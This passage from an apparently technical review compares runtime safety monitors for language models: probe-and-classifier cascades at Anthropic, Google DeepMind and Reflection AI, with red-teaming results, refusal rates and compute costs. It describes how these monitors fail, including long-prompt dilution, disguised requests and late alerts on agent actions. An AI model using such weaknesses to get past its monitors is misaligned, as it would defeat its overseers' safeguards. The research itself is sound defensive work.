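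In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which they developed in three steps. They began with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool than the previous system but needed 50% more computation. They then placed a smaller classifier in front of it, which screened all traffic and passed on about 10%. A false alarm from the smaller classifier leads only to a second check, so this classifier can be more sensitive than one that refuses answers directly.

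In the final system, a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier. It scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the answer, using hidden states that the model has already computed. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange. The system then combines their raw scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 give a combined score of −0.15, or a 46% probability of harm. A system that refused only above 50% would not refuse here, though it would have on the probe score alone. Combining the two works well partly because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two classifiers together.

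Anthropic tested the final system on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment that recorded the system's decisions without affecting what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those flags may have been correct, so needless refusals would have made up at most that share of traffic. But the system covers only a few subjects, and a gate for every kind of harmful answer would probably raise more false alarms.

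The table compares the four versions, with computation measured relative to the previous system.

| System | Computation | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
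| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. A more efficient classifier accounts for roughly a threefold saving, and running it on only 5.5% of traffic accounts for most of the rest. At least one other system in the table has a lower refusal rate. The often-quoted fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% compares the final system with the original one, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

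### How much the red-teaming proves

Anthropic paid people to attack the systems, a practice called red-teaming. The testers looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,736 hours, the testers found one such method for the final system, but none that got the model to answer all eight in that much detail.

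A single success is too few to show that the final system is more secure than the others. At the rate found for the system with two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 successes on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the rate for the separate prompt and answer classifiers, that chance would be 12%. The results are better evidence that the final system saves a great deal of computation without an obvious loss of security.

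Failing to find a method also doesn't prove that none exists. Testers in the same programme found no method that got the system with two classifiers to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found one, using considerable effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues' work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini services to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The versions they tested read only the prompt, so they can't account for what the model then writes. The results are therefore more useful for showing how a monitor that needs little compute can fail when traffic differs from its training data than for evaluating gating during generation.

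A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only about 0.01% of the average. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that scores every window of ten tokens and takes the highest score. It missed only 3% of these attacks, although it was trained on shorter prompts. Long prompts contain more windows that could trigger a false alarm, but the probe flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones.

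On short prompts, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. The higher rate matters for security professionals, who may ask such questions every day.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a classifier based on a large language model. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a system that accepts the probe's decision when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the rest to the language model. One combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though that reduction in errors was within the margin of error. Anthropic's system instead uses the second model to check every exchange that the probe flags.

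Neither the new probes nor the combination solved the problem of disguised requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own missed 20.7% of them, about half as many as the selected probe did. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A probe for agents that can attack computers

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI described the Iris Cyber Probe for the company's Beam model. Beam can work as an agent, so one conversation may contain many commands and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The probe scores every token of the prompt and the answer. Its training labels apply to individual requests, actions and explanations, so the score can fall when the model refuses. The probe would therefore suit a gate that steers an answer only while the score is high, as well as one that stops the answer.

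With a threshold intended to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set and flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations. Kimi K3, reading the text as a separate monitor, detected 72.7% of the harmful passages at a similar setting. At a stricter setting, the probe flagged only 1.0% of harmless conversations but detected 65.0% of harmful passages.

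The probe raised fewer false alarms in everyday use. At the looser setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. Alfano and colleagues had set the threshold using harmless conversations chosen to be challenging, which probably explains much of the difference. The 0.56% rate is still about ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one session can contain many queries.

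The probe's alerts often came late. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, it gave its first alert before or during the first harmful passage in 66% and after that passage in 28%. It gave no alert in the other 6%. A late alert can still prevent further damage, but it may come after an agent has executed a harmful command.

In a separate test, Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam by an automated system. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. Most alerts came before the answer began, but an alert on the last token would also have counted as a block. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't adapt to it. Even so, at least one attack succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, compared with 77 without the probe.

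### Gates and safety training used together

Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI add these gates to models that have their own safeguards. The figures from their systems therefore measure combined protection and don't show how well a gate would work on a model without safety training. Beam's own safeguards had already held the success rate of the recorded attacks to 8.27%, and the probe lowered it to 0.56%. If the probe missed the same share of otherwise successful attacks on a model where 50% succeeded, about 3.4% of all attacks would get through.

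The combination works best when the two safeguards fail on different prompts. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model's training and 10% get past the gate. If the failures are independent, 1% get past both, but the figure could be as high as 10% if the same disguise works against both. A probe reads the hidden states of the model it protects, so shared failures are a reasonable concern. However, Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning results show that a probe can keep detecting harm after the model stops refusing.

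### Why the always-on adapter looked faster

Ma and colleagues timed three versions of their 9-billion-parameter model on 20 harmful requests. Multiplying the time per answer by the tokens per second gives the approximate length of each answer.

| Version | Seconds per answer | Tokens per second | Approximate tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 32.7 | 246 |
| Gated adapter | 8.9 | 20.5 | 183 |
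| Adapter always on | 5.0 | 13.6 | 68 |

The always-on version finished first because it wrote short refusals. But it produced the fewest tokens per second, partly because the time spent processing the picture and prompt was averaged over a much shorter answer.

The gated version took 19% longer than the base model, but it also wrote about a quarter fewer tokens. A fairer comparison estimates how long the base model would have needed for an answer of the same length. If $F$ is the fixed time before writing starts, $n$ the number of tokens and $c$ the time per token, the total is

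$$T = F + n\,c$$

Ma and colleagues don't report $F$. If it were zero, the base model would need 5.6 seconds for 183 tokens. If the always-on adapter took the same time per token as the base model, $F$ would be about 4.1 seconds and the base model would need 6.6 seconds. The gated version's 8.9 seconds is therefore about 34% to 59% longer than the base model would need for the same length, unless the always-on adapter took less time per token than the base model.

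On ordinary requests, the gate should stay closed most of the time and leave the length of the answer unchanged. Monitoring would then slow the model, and shorter answers wouldn't make up the lost time. Ma and colleagues give no timings for such requests. An always-on adapter needn't slow the model at all, because an operator can merge its weights into the model's.

### What monitoring costs at scale

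A linear probe needs very little computation. For a model with $L$ layers and hidden states of $d$ numbers, a probe that reads every layer needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this is about 377,000 operations. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

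Actual slowdowns can be much larger than this estimate, because the software has to move data to the probe and wait for the score. SafeRI's monitor has only 8,194 parameters, so its calculations can't account for a time increase of a third or more. The extra time probably comes from switching the adapter and from software that Ma and colleagues hadn't optimised for speed.

Alfano and colleagues measured a more realistic setup in which 64 people used Beam at once. Four graphics processors (GPUs) ran the model, and the software released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of these GPUs, total output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU reserved for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower than without monitoring. Sharing a GPU is cheaper, so a fifth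 is worth adding only if the shorter wait justifies 25% more hardware.

Each Any-Depth Alignment check takes about as much computation as writing one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to the computation for writing an answer, and checking every 100 adds about 1%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, each check took about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer was. A guard model that had to read a 10,000-token answer from the beginning took nearly 500 milliseconds and needed 938 megabytes of extra memory, while the probe needed 2 to 3 megabytes.

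ProbGuard is a separate language model, but it needed to check each answer only once in the attack tests. The 8-billion-parameter version processed 1,000 partial answers in 36.4 seconds, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version took 12.8 seconds. The larger version let 0.75% of attacks succeed, compared with 2.8% for the smaller one. The smaller version could serve as the first stage of a cascade, but an operator would need to know its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic to estimate how often the second stage would run.
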